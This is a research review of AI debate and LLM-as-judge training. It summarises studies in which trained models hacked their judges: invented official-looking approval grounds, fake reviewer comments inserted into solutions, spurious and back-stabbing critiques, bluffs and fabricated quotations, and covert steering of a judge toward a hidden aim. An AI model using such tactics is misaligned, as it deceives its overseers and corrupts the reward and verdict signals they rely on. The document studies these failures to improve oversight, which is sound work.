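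Recognising the technique may help judges resist it. In the detective study, the 88 people who correctly named the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. The researchers asked about bias only after the verdict, though, so some people may have called a side biased because they had already decided against it.

### The judge's prior beliefs

A debater can also win by defending what the judge already thinks. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this with people and models. The study used 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. For example, a person who thinks supersonic airliners never existed will probably also believe a false claim about how the United States regulated them. Claude Opus 4.5 argued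 both sides, in three speeches of up to 100 words each.

The team collected 507 human judgments across five conditions. About half the participants in each condition began with the wrong general belief. Among people who read a debate and judged it alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). With a single consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which was not a significant change.

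The final accuracy isn't clearly better than chance, though the improvement after debate is encouraging. The percentages fit a group of about 92 people, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 47% to 68% for the final accuracy. The group also started below 50%, so changing answers at random would also have improved its accuracy on average. People who judged a related statement that the debate hadn't covered were right 58.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance either.

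Results for model judges were mixed. When the team gave them no particular belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after debate (p = 0.044), while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9% (p = 0.068) and the much smaller Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. These models had probably seen many of the facts in training, so the stronger ones had little to learn from a debate, which could easily mislead the weaker ones.

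The team also instructed models to hold a true or false general belief. Sonnet copies with the false belief chose the correct statement 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% afterwards, while those with the true belief improved slightly. Debate pushed both groups further towards what they already believed. Debate worked better with Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose copies with the false belief improved from 3.5% to 20.2%. These figures partly measure how strictly a model follows an instruction to play a role, which may differ from how firmly it holds a belief of its own.

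The team did not tell the prompted models that debated in this study what the judge believed, so the models could not tailor their arguments to a particular judge. A trained debater wouldn't need to be told, because if the same model judges every debate, its verdicts will gradually reward arguments that suit its beliefs.

### Why a bias is easier to learn than a skill

Suppose a habit of phrasing raises a debater's chance of winning from 50% to 58.6% on every question, which is the average effect in the detective study. Suppose also that a decisive counterexample raises it to 100% but exists for only one question in ten. The habit adds 8.6 percentage points to the average win rate, and the counterexamples add 5. The debater can also repeat the habit without understanding the question, but has to find each counterexample separately.

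A phrase that slightly sways the judge can appear in hundreds of debates in a single batch, so training has many chances to reinforce it. By contrast, the content of a correct argument about prime numbers won't help with a question about a harbour light. Some real skills transfer, such as testing a formula on a small case, but the debater still has to run each test correctly. Kenton and colleagues observe that convincing a model judge is often easier than solving the task.

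In self-play, both debaters can learn to exploit the judge's biases, and then it helps neither side. But training won't necessarily remove the habit, because a debater that gave it up would start losing verdicts.

A bias sways a judge most when the evidence leaves them undecided. The statistical model in the detective study assumes that a bias changes the log-odds of a verdict by a fixed amount. On that assumption, a bias that raises a side's chance of winning from 50% to 58.6% would, if it favored the wrong side, lower a judge's chance of choosing correctly from 95% to about 93%. The people in that study were close to guessing, so the bias had close to its largest possible effect on them.

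### Training against a model judge with no opponent

Two 2026 studies show what happens when a model trains against a judge and no critic can object. They help show which weaknesses come from the judge itself, although neither study involved debate.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) treated scores from gpt-oss-120b, a large model, as the ground truth. It scored about 164,000 answers to general requests, and they trained smaller judges to imitate its scores. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first. They then trained three models of four to eight billion parameters to earn high scores from the small judges, and used gpt-oss-120b to check the results.

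Models trained with judges that didn't reason first scored higher and higher with their own judge, but their scores with gpt-oss-120b eventually fell. Models trained with reasoning judges scored very well with both, but only by learning to deceive the judges. They gave the judge invented, official-looking grounds for approving the answer instead of doing what the user asked. This appeal to apparent authority worked on almost any request.

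The method also worked on a judge that was not used in training. A trained Llama model with eight billion parameters won about 90% of comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash on the creative-writing questions of Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark that GPT-4.1 judges. It ranked above much stronger models, such as o4-mini. A weak model can therefore find an exploit that works on stronger judges. The team had expected some kind of manipulation and had added a rule against it to the judge's instructions.

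Ordinary accuracy tests would not have predicted this, because after training the two kinds of small judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b almost equally well on a fixed set of answers. Such a test measures how a judge handles answers written by other models, but the answers here came from models that had practised on the judge.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, asked whether the judge's own ability matters more than its lead over the model it is judging. Kenton and colleagues had argued in 2026 that hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model in training. Wang trained two small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school mathematics problems. The judge saw each solution without the reference answer and said whether it was correct. These are some of the results for the smaller model:

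| Judge | Judge's AUC before training | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted late in training | Model's accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.74 | 45% | 99% | 33%, 9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.84 | 27% | 86% | 33%, 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.89 | 16% | 47% | 33%, 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 28% | 76% | 33%, 30% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.83 | 27% | 89% | 33%, 21% |

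The AUC is the chance that the judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Across all 12 combinations of model and judge, training fooled judges less deeply when their AUC was higher (a rank correlation of −0.69). The judge's lead over the model had no clear relationship with how deeply the judge was fooled.

In one comparison that Wang planned in advance, training fooled the 3B judge about 3.5 times sooner than the 7B judge, even though the 3B judge was further ahead of the 0.5B model than the 7B judge was of the 1.5B model. If the lead were what mattered, the 3B judge should have taken at least as long to fool. But with only 12 combinations, the study can't formally separate the two explanations. It also hardly tests the situation that Kenton and colleagues described, because only one of the judges was smaller than the model it judged.

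None of the 12 combinations raised average accuracy on new problems by more than four percentage points. When Wang rewarded the 1.5B model for answers that were actually correct, its accuracy rose by 5.4 points, so the judge caused the smaller gains in that case. The 0.5B model did not clearly improve even with correct rewards.

These models mostly wrote fluent solutions with ordinary mistakes, rather than learning a trick like the one that fooled GPT-4.1. The 7B judge accepted one solution in which every step was right except the final addition. Zhou (2026) argues in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* that the weakness is built into this kind of judging, because a model's verdict on an answer it has been shown is an unreliable guide to whether the answer is correct. A critic could point out an incorrect sum, which the judge could then check.

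### When a critic improves the verdict

A critic helps only if the judge uses its arguments well. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared consultancy with a debate in which one copy of a model proposed a solution and another copy agreed or disagreed with it. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The tasks were competitive programming problems and visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, and the judge could see everything the debaters saw. The table shows how adding a critic changed macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions.

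| Debater | Judge | Task | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 |

The first three improvements were significant, though the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. Most of the benefit came from the judge rejecting more wrong solutions. In those pairings, it accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of them and rejected about as many correct ones as before.

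Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate works only if the critic is better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge treats the critique as a claim to check. In the last two pairings, the critic was only about as good as the judge. The share of cases in which the judge checked the solution also fell by tens of percentage points when a critic was added. The judge summarised the critic's opinion as if it were testimony and often stopped checking for itself.

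Both conditions held in three pairings and neither held in the other two, so the experiment can't show whether either condition alone would be enough. The team says five pairings are enough to support a hypothesis but not a general law.

A later blog post by the same team, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), added mathematics problems and found that even a judge that benefits from debate may be deferring to the critic. For the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall (roughly, how often it reached the right verdict) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. The team thought much of the judge's behaviour was "rubber stamping", even though they had told it to check solutions for itself. Questions that fool the critic are probably also harder for the judge, which could explain part of the gap.

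Whether debate appears to help in mathematics also depends on what it is compared with. With the gpt-oss models, the judge scored 0.746 in debate, 0.682 in consultancy, and 0.750 when it saw only the solution, without any arguments. The critic apparently only undid the harm caused by the consultant's advocacy.

A commenter on the blog post objected that this was a "scaffolded grader" rather than adversarial debate, because the critic was free to agree with the proposer. The team accepted that the format is not adversarial. Its critics also had no training on verdicts. A critic rewarded whenever the judge rejects a solution could easily exploit a judge that defers to critics. The next section covers how trained critics have used long or spurious objections.

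### Systematic errors and juries

A debater can learn to exploit a judge's systematic mistakes, while random mistakes add noise to training. Suppose a judge is wrong about 1% of the small claims that might end a debate, and always about the same ones. If a dishonest debater can steer the debate towards any of 100 such claims and has learned which ones fool the judge, there is a 63% chance that the judge is wrong about at least one of them.

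Three judges deciding by majority could reduce this risk. If each independently misjudges 1% of claims, two or more will misjudge the same claim only about 0.03% of the time. The chance that the debater finds such a claim among 100 falls to about 3%. If all three judges have the same weaknesses, the chance stays at 63%.

Voudouris, Witte and Akata proposed diverse juries in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026). According to Carro and colleagues, the paper shows how a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argues on theoretical grounds that a jury could reduce the risk. It also warns that jurors who share biases will make the same mistake however many there are, and that judges have to be reliable on the worst claims a debater could steer towards, not just on average.

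Carro and colleagues tested several kinds of jury. When they combined the verdicts of people who had judged separately, giving more weight to confident verdicts, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it (p = 0.028). With simple majority voting, it rose from 43.1% to 62.5%. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% afterwards.

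Juries of models were less successful. Voting did not significantly improve their accuracy, and seven judges did no better than three. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% (p = 0.022). Copies in the minority tended to give in to the majority. In panels that didn't need to agree, they gave in more often when they were right (25.8%) than when they were wrong (17.7%).

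Discussion did help juries of seven that mixed several models, raising accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% (p = 0.006). In these juries, judges in the minority changed their minds more often when they were wrong than when they were right. This fits the case for diversity, but the team had also given each judge in the mixed juries a different demographic persona, so the benefit may not have come from mixing models. The team also did not test voting in mixed juries, which would have been the closest test of whether independent errors cancel out.

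Judges also disagree with one another. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, a jury of models was unanimous in only 38.3% of its decisions. The researchers had no correct answers to check the jury's verdicts against, so they left the verdicts out of their main findings.

All of these jury tests used debates between prompted models. A debater trained against a fixed jury could learn whatever fools most of its members. The exploit that carried over from gpt-oss-120b to GPT-4.1 shows that models from different generations can share a weakness. It's unknown how diverse a jury must be to prevent this.

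### Slanted arguments behind a correct verdict

A debater can leave a judge with a slanted view even if the judge never makes a mistake. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) study debaters that have a hidden aim besides winning, rather than biased judges. The debater argues for the right answer and wins, but among the arguments that would win, it picks those that also serve its hidden aim.

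The debater's payoff can be described as Φ + λΨ, where Φ measures success at the official task, Ψ measures success at a hidden aim, and λ is how much the debater cares about the hidden aim. This is dangerous when many strategies score almost equally well on Φ but very differently on Ψ. For example, a debater could use only true evidence but choose and order it so that the judge also forms a particular opinion about something else.

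The worked example is a debate about the output of a long computation. At each step, one debater estimates the probability that the next digit is a 1, and the opponent can stop the debate and ask the judge to check. The judge rules against the estimate only if it is off by at least 1/(4*d*), where *d* is 150*K*, rounded up, and *K* measures how sensitive the computation is to small errors. If *K* were 1, for example, the judge would tolerate errors smaller than about 0.0017.

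Within that margin, the debater can push its estimates slightly up or down to give the judge information about an unrelated question. Each step reveals very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of steps, while the debater's chance of winning hardly changes. Holland and colleagues suggest having the opponent check whether the estimates consistently lean in one direction across many steps. This would limit the tactic but give the judge more work. A jury wouldn't help, because every member would already vote for the right answer.

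## What debaters learned when trained by reinforcement

Few teams have trained language models on debate verdicts. Ansh Radhakrishnan reported an early attempt in a 2023 progress update from Anthropic. According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Radhakrishnan used reinforcement learning to train Claude for debates with one speech per side, and judges did not become significantly more accurate. Radhakrishnan's project and the one in the 2024 paper both used questions about stories and gave debaters the false answer half the time.

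### Training on assigned answers

The 2024 team, at New York University, first trained a Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters to imitate debates by people and by GPT-4. The team then used a variant of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the better of two outputs for the same prompt more likely. This is simpler than the reinforcement learning in later studies because the team could generate and score a large batch of debates before training on any of them.

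To produce the pairs, the model debated a copy of itself, and one chosen side wrote two alternative speeches at each of its two turns, which led to four possible endings. A second speech's score was the judge's confidence in the chosen side at the end of that version of the debate, and a first speech's score was the average over the two endings that followed it. The judge was a GPT-4-Turbo model that the team had fine-tuned on about 1,600 transcripts with human verdicts, partly because the original version had agreed with consultants 72% of the time.

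The New York University team modified DPO, which ordinarily uses only which speech did better, to also use the size of the difference. The target preference was σ(7 × (*c*₁ − *c*₂)), where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the two scores and σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. If the scores are 0.8 and 0.6, the target is σ(1.4), or about 80%. A setting called β, here 0.5, determines how far the model must move to meet that target. In this example, the ratio of the first speech's probability to the second's must rise to *e* to the power 1.4/0.5, or about 16, times its value in the starting model.

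Two rounds of DPO raised the debater's estimated win rate against the average saved version of the model from 31% to 67%. Judge accuracy on 433 test questions rose by 4 percentage points (p < 10⁻⁶). The gain was significant both on questions the starting model got right and on those it got wrong.

Training consultants in the same way also raised their win rate, from 36% to about 50%, but the judge became no more accurate. Half of the consultants were defending false answers, so the training had made them more persuasive for both true and false answers.

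After DPO, the debater's speeches contained 96% more quoted words. The consultant became repetitive and quoted 70% less, although that drop was barely significant. When the team replaced the judge with an ordinary GPT-4o, debaters that had done well with the first judge also did well with the second (a correlation of 0.98). The correlation for consultants was only 0.51, which suggests that they had partly learned the first judge's quirks.

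Another experiment helps show that training against an opponent made a difference. The team trained new models for a single speech per side, then showed the judge one speech for each answer. Neither speaker had seen the other's speech, so debaters and consultants were doing the same task. In the second half of training, the judge was more accurate with the debaters than with the consultants, and the difference was significant except against the final version of the consultant.

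However, debaters did not clearly learn to refute lies. Judges were about as accurate after one speech per side as after two, which was also true in the earlier studies of prompted debaters.

Quoting the story more doesn't always make a debater more honest. In one published debate, two copies of the trained model debated why a family was travelling together. One side quoted a woman's remark about having all the babies they wanted as proof that the family were missionaries. The other quoted a grandfather's boast about making a hundred million dollars as proof that they were travelling to make money. Both quotations were genuine, but one side had been assigned a false answer to defend. The judge saw a tag on any quotation that didn't match the story, so invented quotations had little chance of winning.

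### A critic that attacked correct solutions

The next experiments let the proposer choose its own answer. A small project published in 2026 trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on harder problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions. One copy of the model proposed a solution, another criticised it, and a much weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged. In a longer version, the proposer replied to the critic, who then spoke last. The project compared these debates with two runs that had no critic. The judge determined the proposer's reward in one run, and a check against the correct answer determined it in the other.

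Proposer accuracy rose in every run. With the Llama judge, both forms of debate did better than the judge alone and worse than the answer check, as the researchers had expected. When the Qwen model was also the judge, the runs were hard to tell apart because it could already recognise correct solutions almost perfectly.

In the longer debates, the Llama judge's accuracy fell sharply after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The same thing happened with the Qwen judge, but more slowly and to a lesser extent.

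The researchers read transcripts and found that the critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, repetitive language, calling it incomplete and "not sufficient as a proof" whether or not it contained a mistake. They named this the spurious-critique strategy. In the longer debates, the critic also learned a strategy they called back-stabbing, in which it first said that the solution appeared correct, then declared it INCORRECT in the final speech, when the proposer could no longer reply.

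The proposer kept improving even though the judge rejected so much correct work, partly because of how the training algorithm used rewards. For each problem, it ran eight debates and compared each proposer's reward with the average of the eight. Suppose four of the solutions are right, and the judge accepts 10% of right solutions and 2% of wrong ones. The average reward is 0.06, so right solutions score 0.04 above average and wrong ones 0.04 below. If the judge had accepted 90% and 30%, the differences would have been 0.30. The critic's bluster makes the training signal much weaker, but the signal still favors right solutions unless the judge starts rejecting right and wrong solutions equally often.

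The researchers blamed the debate rules more than the models. The critic was rewarded only when the judge rejected the solution, whether or not the critique was honest, and it always spoke last. The researchers suggested penalising the critic when the proposer can show that its objection is spurious, or having both sides give their final statements simultaneously. They had not yet tested either change, so they couldn't tell how much of the problem came from the reward and how much from the speaking order.

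The main results come from a single random seed, with one run of each kind. The researchers also put more work into the prompts for debate than into those for the proposer alone, and they did not compare the trained critic with an untrained one. Kenton and colleagues add that the Qwen model could already solve most of these problems and judge most solutions, which they think is why the researchers had to cap the model's reasoning at 768 tokens. The evidence that debate improved the proposer is therefore fairly weak. The evidence about the critic's behaviour is stronger, since the behaviour appeared with both judges and the rejection rates match the transcripts.

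### Debate training at Google DeepMind

In their 2026 experiments, Kenton and colleagues used stronger models and harder problems, like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both the proposer and the critic, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was the judge. On its own, the judge solved about 67% of the problems held back for testing. The proposer started slightly below that and soon passed it.

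The proposer's reward was *r*, its share of eight judge votes, and the critic's was 1 − *r*. Neither reward depended on the correct answers, so a critic that confirmed a correct solution might get nothing, while one that swayed two votes with a doubtful objection would get 0.25.

The team tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). It sorts verdicts into four groups: correct solutions accepted (TP) or rejected (FN), and wrong solutions accepted (FP) or rejected (TN). The formula is:

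MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The judge in the first section's example, which rejected all 20 wrong solutions and 70 of the 80 correct ones, has an MCC of (10 × 20 − 0 × 70) / √(10 × 80 × 20 × 90), or 200/1,200, which is about 0.17. If a proposer instead persuades the judge to accept 79 of the 80 correct solutions and 18 of the 20 wrong ones, the judge is right 81% of the time, but its MCC is only about 0.21. The MCC therefore falls whichever debater exploits the judge.

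When the proposer trained alone, its reward kept rising while the judge's MCC fell steadily. Its accuracy rose, peaked, and then declined. With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off instead of declining. This is useful because in a real application nobody would have the correct answers needed to tell when to stop training.

Debate also reached a slightly higher peak accuracy. The lone proposer peaked at 72.6%, the proposer with a critic at 74.7%, and a proposer trained on the correct answers at 77.3%. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the lone proposer and the one trained on correct answers.

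That 45% is imprecise because the team had only one run with correct answers, though it pooled three runs for the lone proposer and four for debate. If that one run's true peak were 75.9%, the lower end of the team's 95% interval, debate would have closed about 65% of the gap. The team estimates a 99.87% chance that debate's peak was higher than the lone proposer's, but says this overstates the certainty because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

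### A proposer that wrote its own verdict

The lone proposer wrote more confident solutions and also inserted fake comments from the judge or from Bob, the name its prompt gave to an opponent who would look for errors. These comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training and in almost all of them by 60%.

In one published example, a secretary types letters from the top of a pile. The boss delivers nine letters in order during the day, and by lunch the secretary has typed letter 8. The problem is to count the possible orders for typing the rest. The proposer assumed that letter 9 would arrive after lunch and be typed first, which gave 128 orders. The correct answer is 704, because the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive at any point in the afternoon.

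The proposer followed its solution with a series of invented reviews. In one, a reviewer named Bob checked each step and found no flaw. In others, a fictional judge called the logic clean and the explanation easy to follow. The real judge then repeated the proposer's reasoning and accepted the answer. Over training, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. This happened even though the judge had instructions to ignore persuasive language.

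The team did not find this kind of impersonation late in training when there was a real critic. A likely reason is that an invented review saying "Bob can't find flaws" is less convincing when a real critic's objections appear below it. The proposer still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. The team says it doesn't fully understand which kinds of exploitation debate prevents or why.

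The results also support the earlier argument that a bias is easier to learn than a skill. When the proposer trained on correct answers, it did much better on its training problems than on new ones, but the gap in reward was much smaller when it trained on the judge's verdicts. Training on only a fifth of the problems widened the gap a great deal with correct answers and only slightly with verdicts. The proposer's ability to persuade the judge apparently transferred to new problems more easily than its ability to solve them.

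Two other ways of protecting the judge failed. Asking it to choose the better of two solutions led to faster exploitation, and making the proposer write short numbered steps lowered peak accuracy and eventually made the exploitation worse. In preliminary tests, a fixed critic did no better than no critic. In Arcadia Alignment's selection experiments, by contrast, a prompted critic reduced overfitting. A fixed critic may be enough against a proposer chosen from 50 samples but not against one that keeps learning.

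### Word limits and nitpicking

These results depend on limiting the length of the critic's critiques. In preliminary runs without a word limit, critiques grew much longer, and the critic won on almost every problem because the judge favoured longer text. Kenton and colleagues say in their blog post that proposer accuracy collapsed during training. For the main runs, they set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced the critic's reward in proportion to any excess. The critic's private reasoning had no length limit.

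The team thinks debate training will probably produce a critic that exploits the judge unless developers restrict the players. Limiting the length of critiques has a drawback, because a short critique may not be able to explain a subtle mistake. It also makes the success of debate harder to interpret. The critic's main tactic for misleading the judge was fairly obvious, so the team could block it with a simple rule. A less obvious tactic might have been harder to notice or block.

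Within the limits, the critic mostly learned to point out steps that the proposer had skipped or not justified, which the judge found persuasive, and to complain about ambiguous wording in the problem, such as whether the numbers had to be real. The complaints about wording occasionally won some of the eight votes, but rarely a majority. With 150 words, the critic used more bold text and emphatic language and sometimes dominated the debate, although proposer accuracy stayed stable.

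Some critiques were honest and useful. In one debate, a proposer tried to minimize an expression by finding a limit that its variables supposedly could not cross. The critic correctly replied that the variables could not reach that limit, because an equation that needed three positive solutions would have only one real solution there. The judge ruled against the proposer.

In another debate, the proposer had correctly found two values of *x* that made three logarithms form a geometric sequence, and had ruled out the case where the first term was zero. The critic claimed that this separate check contradicted the rest of the solution, and called it the "single, outcome-changing error". The phrase came from the critic's instructions, which were to look for such an error if the solution was wrong. The judge worked through the algebra again and rejected the objection.

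The honest version of the two critic instructions described earlier called the critic an "Honest Broker" and said that misleading the judge would be a failure of its role. Critics often conceded early in training but rarely did so by late training, and they ended up with the same adversarial, nitpicking behaviour under both versions. The instruction to be honest therefore made little lasting difference when lying earned more reward. The Qwen project's prompts also included a note about truth-seeking, but the project did not test the effect of removing it.

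Training the critic for longer may not have changed much. Debates between proposers and critics from different stages of training showed that the critic improved over roughly the first 25% of training and the proposer over roughly the first 40%, after which neither improved consistently. So there was little sign that the critic was still developing a more elaborate strategy when training ended, at least with a limit of 100 words.

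### Invented quotations and a weaker judge

The clearest evidence that training taught debaters to fabricate comes from a variation in which Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge. They turned off its private reasoning and limited its written response to fewer than 50 words, so it was unlikely to solve the problems itself.

Against this judge, which was easily swayed, the critic relied mainly on bluffing. It routinely invented quotations or falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem, and it put its claims in bold or capital letters. Almost all of its valid criticisms were about the proposer's copying errors.

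This judge could see the text that the critic claimed to be quoting, unlike the judges in the story experiments or the reward models in the disputed study by Wen and colleagues. It could have compared a quotation with the solution directly above it. Invented quotations can therefore work even when the source is visible, if the judge doesn't check them. A program that looks for exact matches, like the one Khan and colleagues used, would catch these inventions with little computation, but it would not catch a false claim about what the problem means.

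With the weakened judge, the MCC held up best when the proposer could rebut the critique, less well with a critique alone, and worst with no critic. Adding the rebuttal raised proposer accuracy almost to the level reached with the standard judge and no rebuttal. The judge also paid more attention to the mathematics again. This fits the Qwen researchers' suspicion about the last word, but the rebuttal also gave the judge more information, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of speaking order.

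The proposer used its final turn to correct the record, but it also learned to use bold text and capitals and to accuse the critic. In one published case, the critic vaguely asked the judge to look closely at a derivative that was correct. The proposer explained why the derivative was right and called the critique baseless, and the judge accepted the solution. The team considers the improvement tentative evidence in favour of extra rounds, but says that neither debater behaved as it had hoped.

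### Instructions to lie

The team also tested how training affects debaters prompted to lie. It told some proposers to solve the problem privately, then hide one subtle mistake that would produce a wrong final answer. At first, the proposers did this clumsily, jumping to answers that did not follow from their working. Some revealed the instruction with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Prompted debaters in the earlier studies had undermined their own lies in much the same way.

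One of these proposers had to find the smallest whole number whose second through eighth roots, all rounded down, were different from one another and from the number itself. It showed that its method failed in every case it tried, then gave 1,024 as the answer. The correct answer is 4,096. The judge noticed that the proposer's answer did not follow from its work and ruled against the proposer.

During training, these proposers learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems correctly rather than to lie better. They eventually reached about the same peak accuracy as proposers with ordinary prompts and, with a critic present, helped the judge about as much. The team suggests that giving the right answer was an easier way to win. This supports the theory behind debate, although proposers without a critic also learned to ignore the instruction. They did so over about the first 20% of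 training, then began to exploit the judge.

Training did not correct lying critics in the same way. The team told some critics to argue for whichever verdict was wrong and let them invent errors if the solution was correct. These critics began badly, often missing obvious mistakes or conceding to wrong solutions. Later, with the weakened judge, they invented arithmetic errors and other flaws, and the judge believed them. The proposers still improved about as much as they did against ordinary critics, but the judge did worse.

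A proposer can abandon a false answer if the true one wins more often, but a critic can't make a correct solution wrong, so it has to lie, mislead or lose. This probably explains much of the difference in what they learned. The team also points out that a prompt to lie is a mild test. A model that has already learned to deceive in training might be harder to change.

The critic's dishonesty probably wasn't mainly due to a lack of ability. In a separate experiment, the team held the proposer fixed and rewarded the critic for classifying the proposer's solutions correctly, as checked against the known answers. The critic learned to do this reasonably well. When the team instead rewarded it for convincing the judge of the right verdict, it improved only slowly. The judge's votes may have been too hard to change, or too noisy for the critic to learn from.

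### What was counted

The evidence for these strategies varies in quality. The New York University team counted quoted words and repeated quotations. The Qwen project measured how often the judge rejected correct solutions, but its description of the critic's methods comes from reading transcripts. Kenton and colleagues counted the lone proposer's impersonations. They found the nitpicking, bluffing and invented quotations through a partly automated review of transcripts but give no rates, so the statement that the critic "routinely" invented quotations could mean a wide range of frequencies.

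None of the three reports describes an obfuscated argument. The New York University paper mentions the tactic only as something that stronger models might discover. Short speeches made it difficult for critics to attempt, and simpler methods were already winning. Debaters exploited the judge's biases first, as the earlier reasoning about gradual learning predicted. The proposers in the DeepMind runs had the most room for a long, tangled argument because their solutions had no word limit, but they tended to skip steps instead, which gave the critic something specific to attack. However, neither 2026 study reports how often a critic recognised that a solution was wrong but could not find the error, so some obfuscated arguments could have gone unnoticed.

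In the table, "C" marks behaviour that researchers counted and "T" marks behaviour that they only observed in transcripts or preliminary runs.

| Study | Debaters and judge | Sides assigned? | Restrictions | Strategies learned | Judge accuracy | Proposer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* | Llama 3 8B; fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo | Yes | Two speeches each; quotation check | More quotation (C) | Up 4 points | Not applicable |
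| Qwen project, 2026 | Qwen3-30B; Llama 3.1 8B | No | 768 tokens per turn | Spurious critiques, back-stabbing (T) | Fell sharply in longer debates | Rose |
| Kenton and colleagues, main runs | Gemini 2.5 Flash class; Flash Lite | No | Critiques of 50–150 words | Finding real gaps, nitpicking (T) | MCC stable for much longer than without a critic | Peaked at 74.7% and held |
| Kenton and colleagues, weakened judge | Same debaters; Flash Lite without reasoning | No | Word limits; judge's response under 50 words | Bluffs, invented quotations (T) | MCC less stable; better with a rebuttal | With a rebuttal, nearly matched the main runs |
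| Kenton and colleagues, no word limit | Gemini models, preliminary runs | No | None on critique length | Winning through length (T) | Critic won almost every debate | Collapsed |

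## Whether current experiments understate the danger

The DeepMind experiments could be cited for or against debate. The critic learned to bluff and invent quotations, but the proposer's answers stayed accurate. Which result matters more depends on whether one wants to know how often a liar wins, how dishonest the model becomes through training, or how bad the worst case is.

### Win rates, the final model and the worst case

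A low win rate for liars doesn't guarantee that training will produce an honest model. In the main human trial by Khan and colleagues, the false side won 12% of debates. If a lie had a 12% chance of winning on every question, a debater that could choose its own answer would do best by always telling the truth. But the average would also be 12% if a lie always won on 12% of the questions and never on the rest, and the debater would then do best by lying on that 12%. Real training wouldn't separate the questions this cleanly, because what a model learns from one question affects its answers to others.

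How bad the worst case is depends on which questions are answered wrongly. A single wrong answer about whether a new AI system is safe to release might do harm, unlike a wrong answer about the plot of a story.

| Quantity | Experiments that bear on it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| How often a liar wins | The prompted debates of 2023 to 2025; the New York University training run, which assigned answers | A liar with long practice against a good opponent |
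| How dishonest the final model is | The Qwen project and Kenton and colleagues, which tracked proposer accuracy; Arcadia Alignment, as an approximation | Tasks other than mathematics, and behaviour outside debates |
| How bad the worst case is | The physics debates of 2020, and proofs about debate protocols | Any estimate of how often a trained model would reach it |

### The case that they do

The argument that current experiments understate the danger has four premises:

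1. Most experiments sample from prompted models, and samples miss rare strategies.
2. Developers have trained these models to be honest, so they lie badly.
3. The rules of the debate remove some strategies in advance.
4. The few training runs have been short and have used tasks with checkable answers.

If all four hold, a debater with more training, fewer restrictions and vaguer questions would lie in ways that no experiment has recorded, and would win more often.

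The arithmetic behind the point about sampling is sound, but training has so far turned up mostly foreseeable strategies. Two years before a trained critic used long speeches and misquotation, Khan and colleagues had measured their judges' preference for long speeches and seen models misquote stories. The lone proposer learned to write fake comments from the judge, which is a better example of a strategy that sampling might miss.

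Honesty training still makes models reluctant to lie when prompted to. In a 2026 study, Carro and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides and required each debater to stick to reasoning that matched its assigned side. They thought that debaters trained to be truthful might otherwise drift towards a shared position and express it in different words. This reluctance is a good reason to distrust the win rates of prompted liars. It matters less for training runs, because a developer would probably start debate training from the same honest model, which would be just as reluctant to lie. But the reluctance may fade during training. Late in its training, the DeepMind critic rarely conceded, even when its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions.

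An experiment can include a rule that blocks a dishonest strategy and still test what a developer would build, as long as the developer can keep the rule when training a real system. Quotation checks are easy to keep wherever there is a text to check against. Word limits are harder to keep, and judge hacking could well return in tasks that need long critiques.

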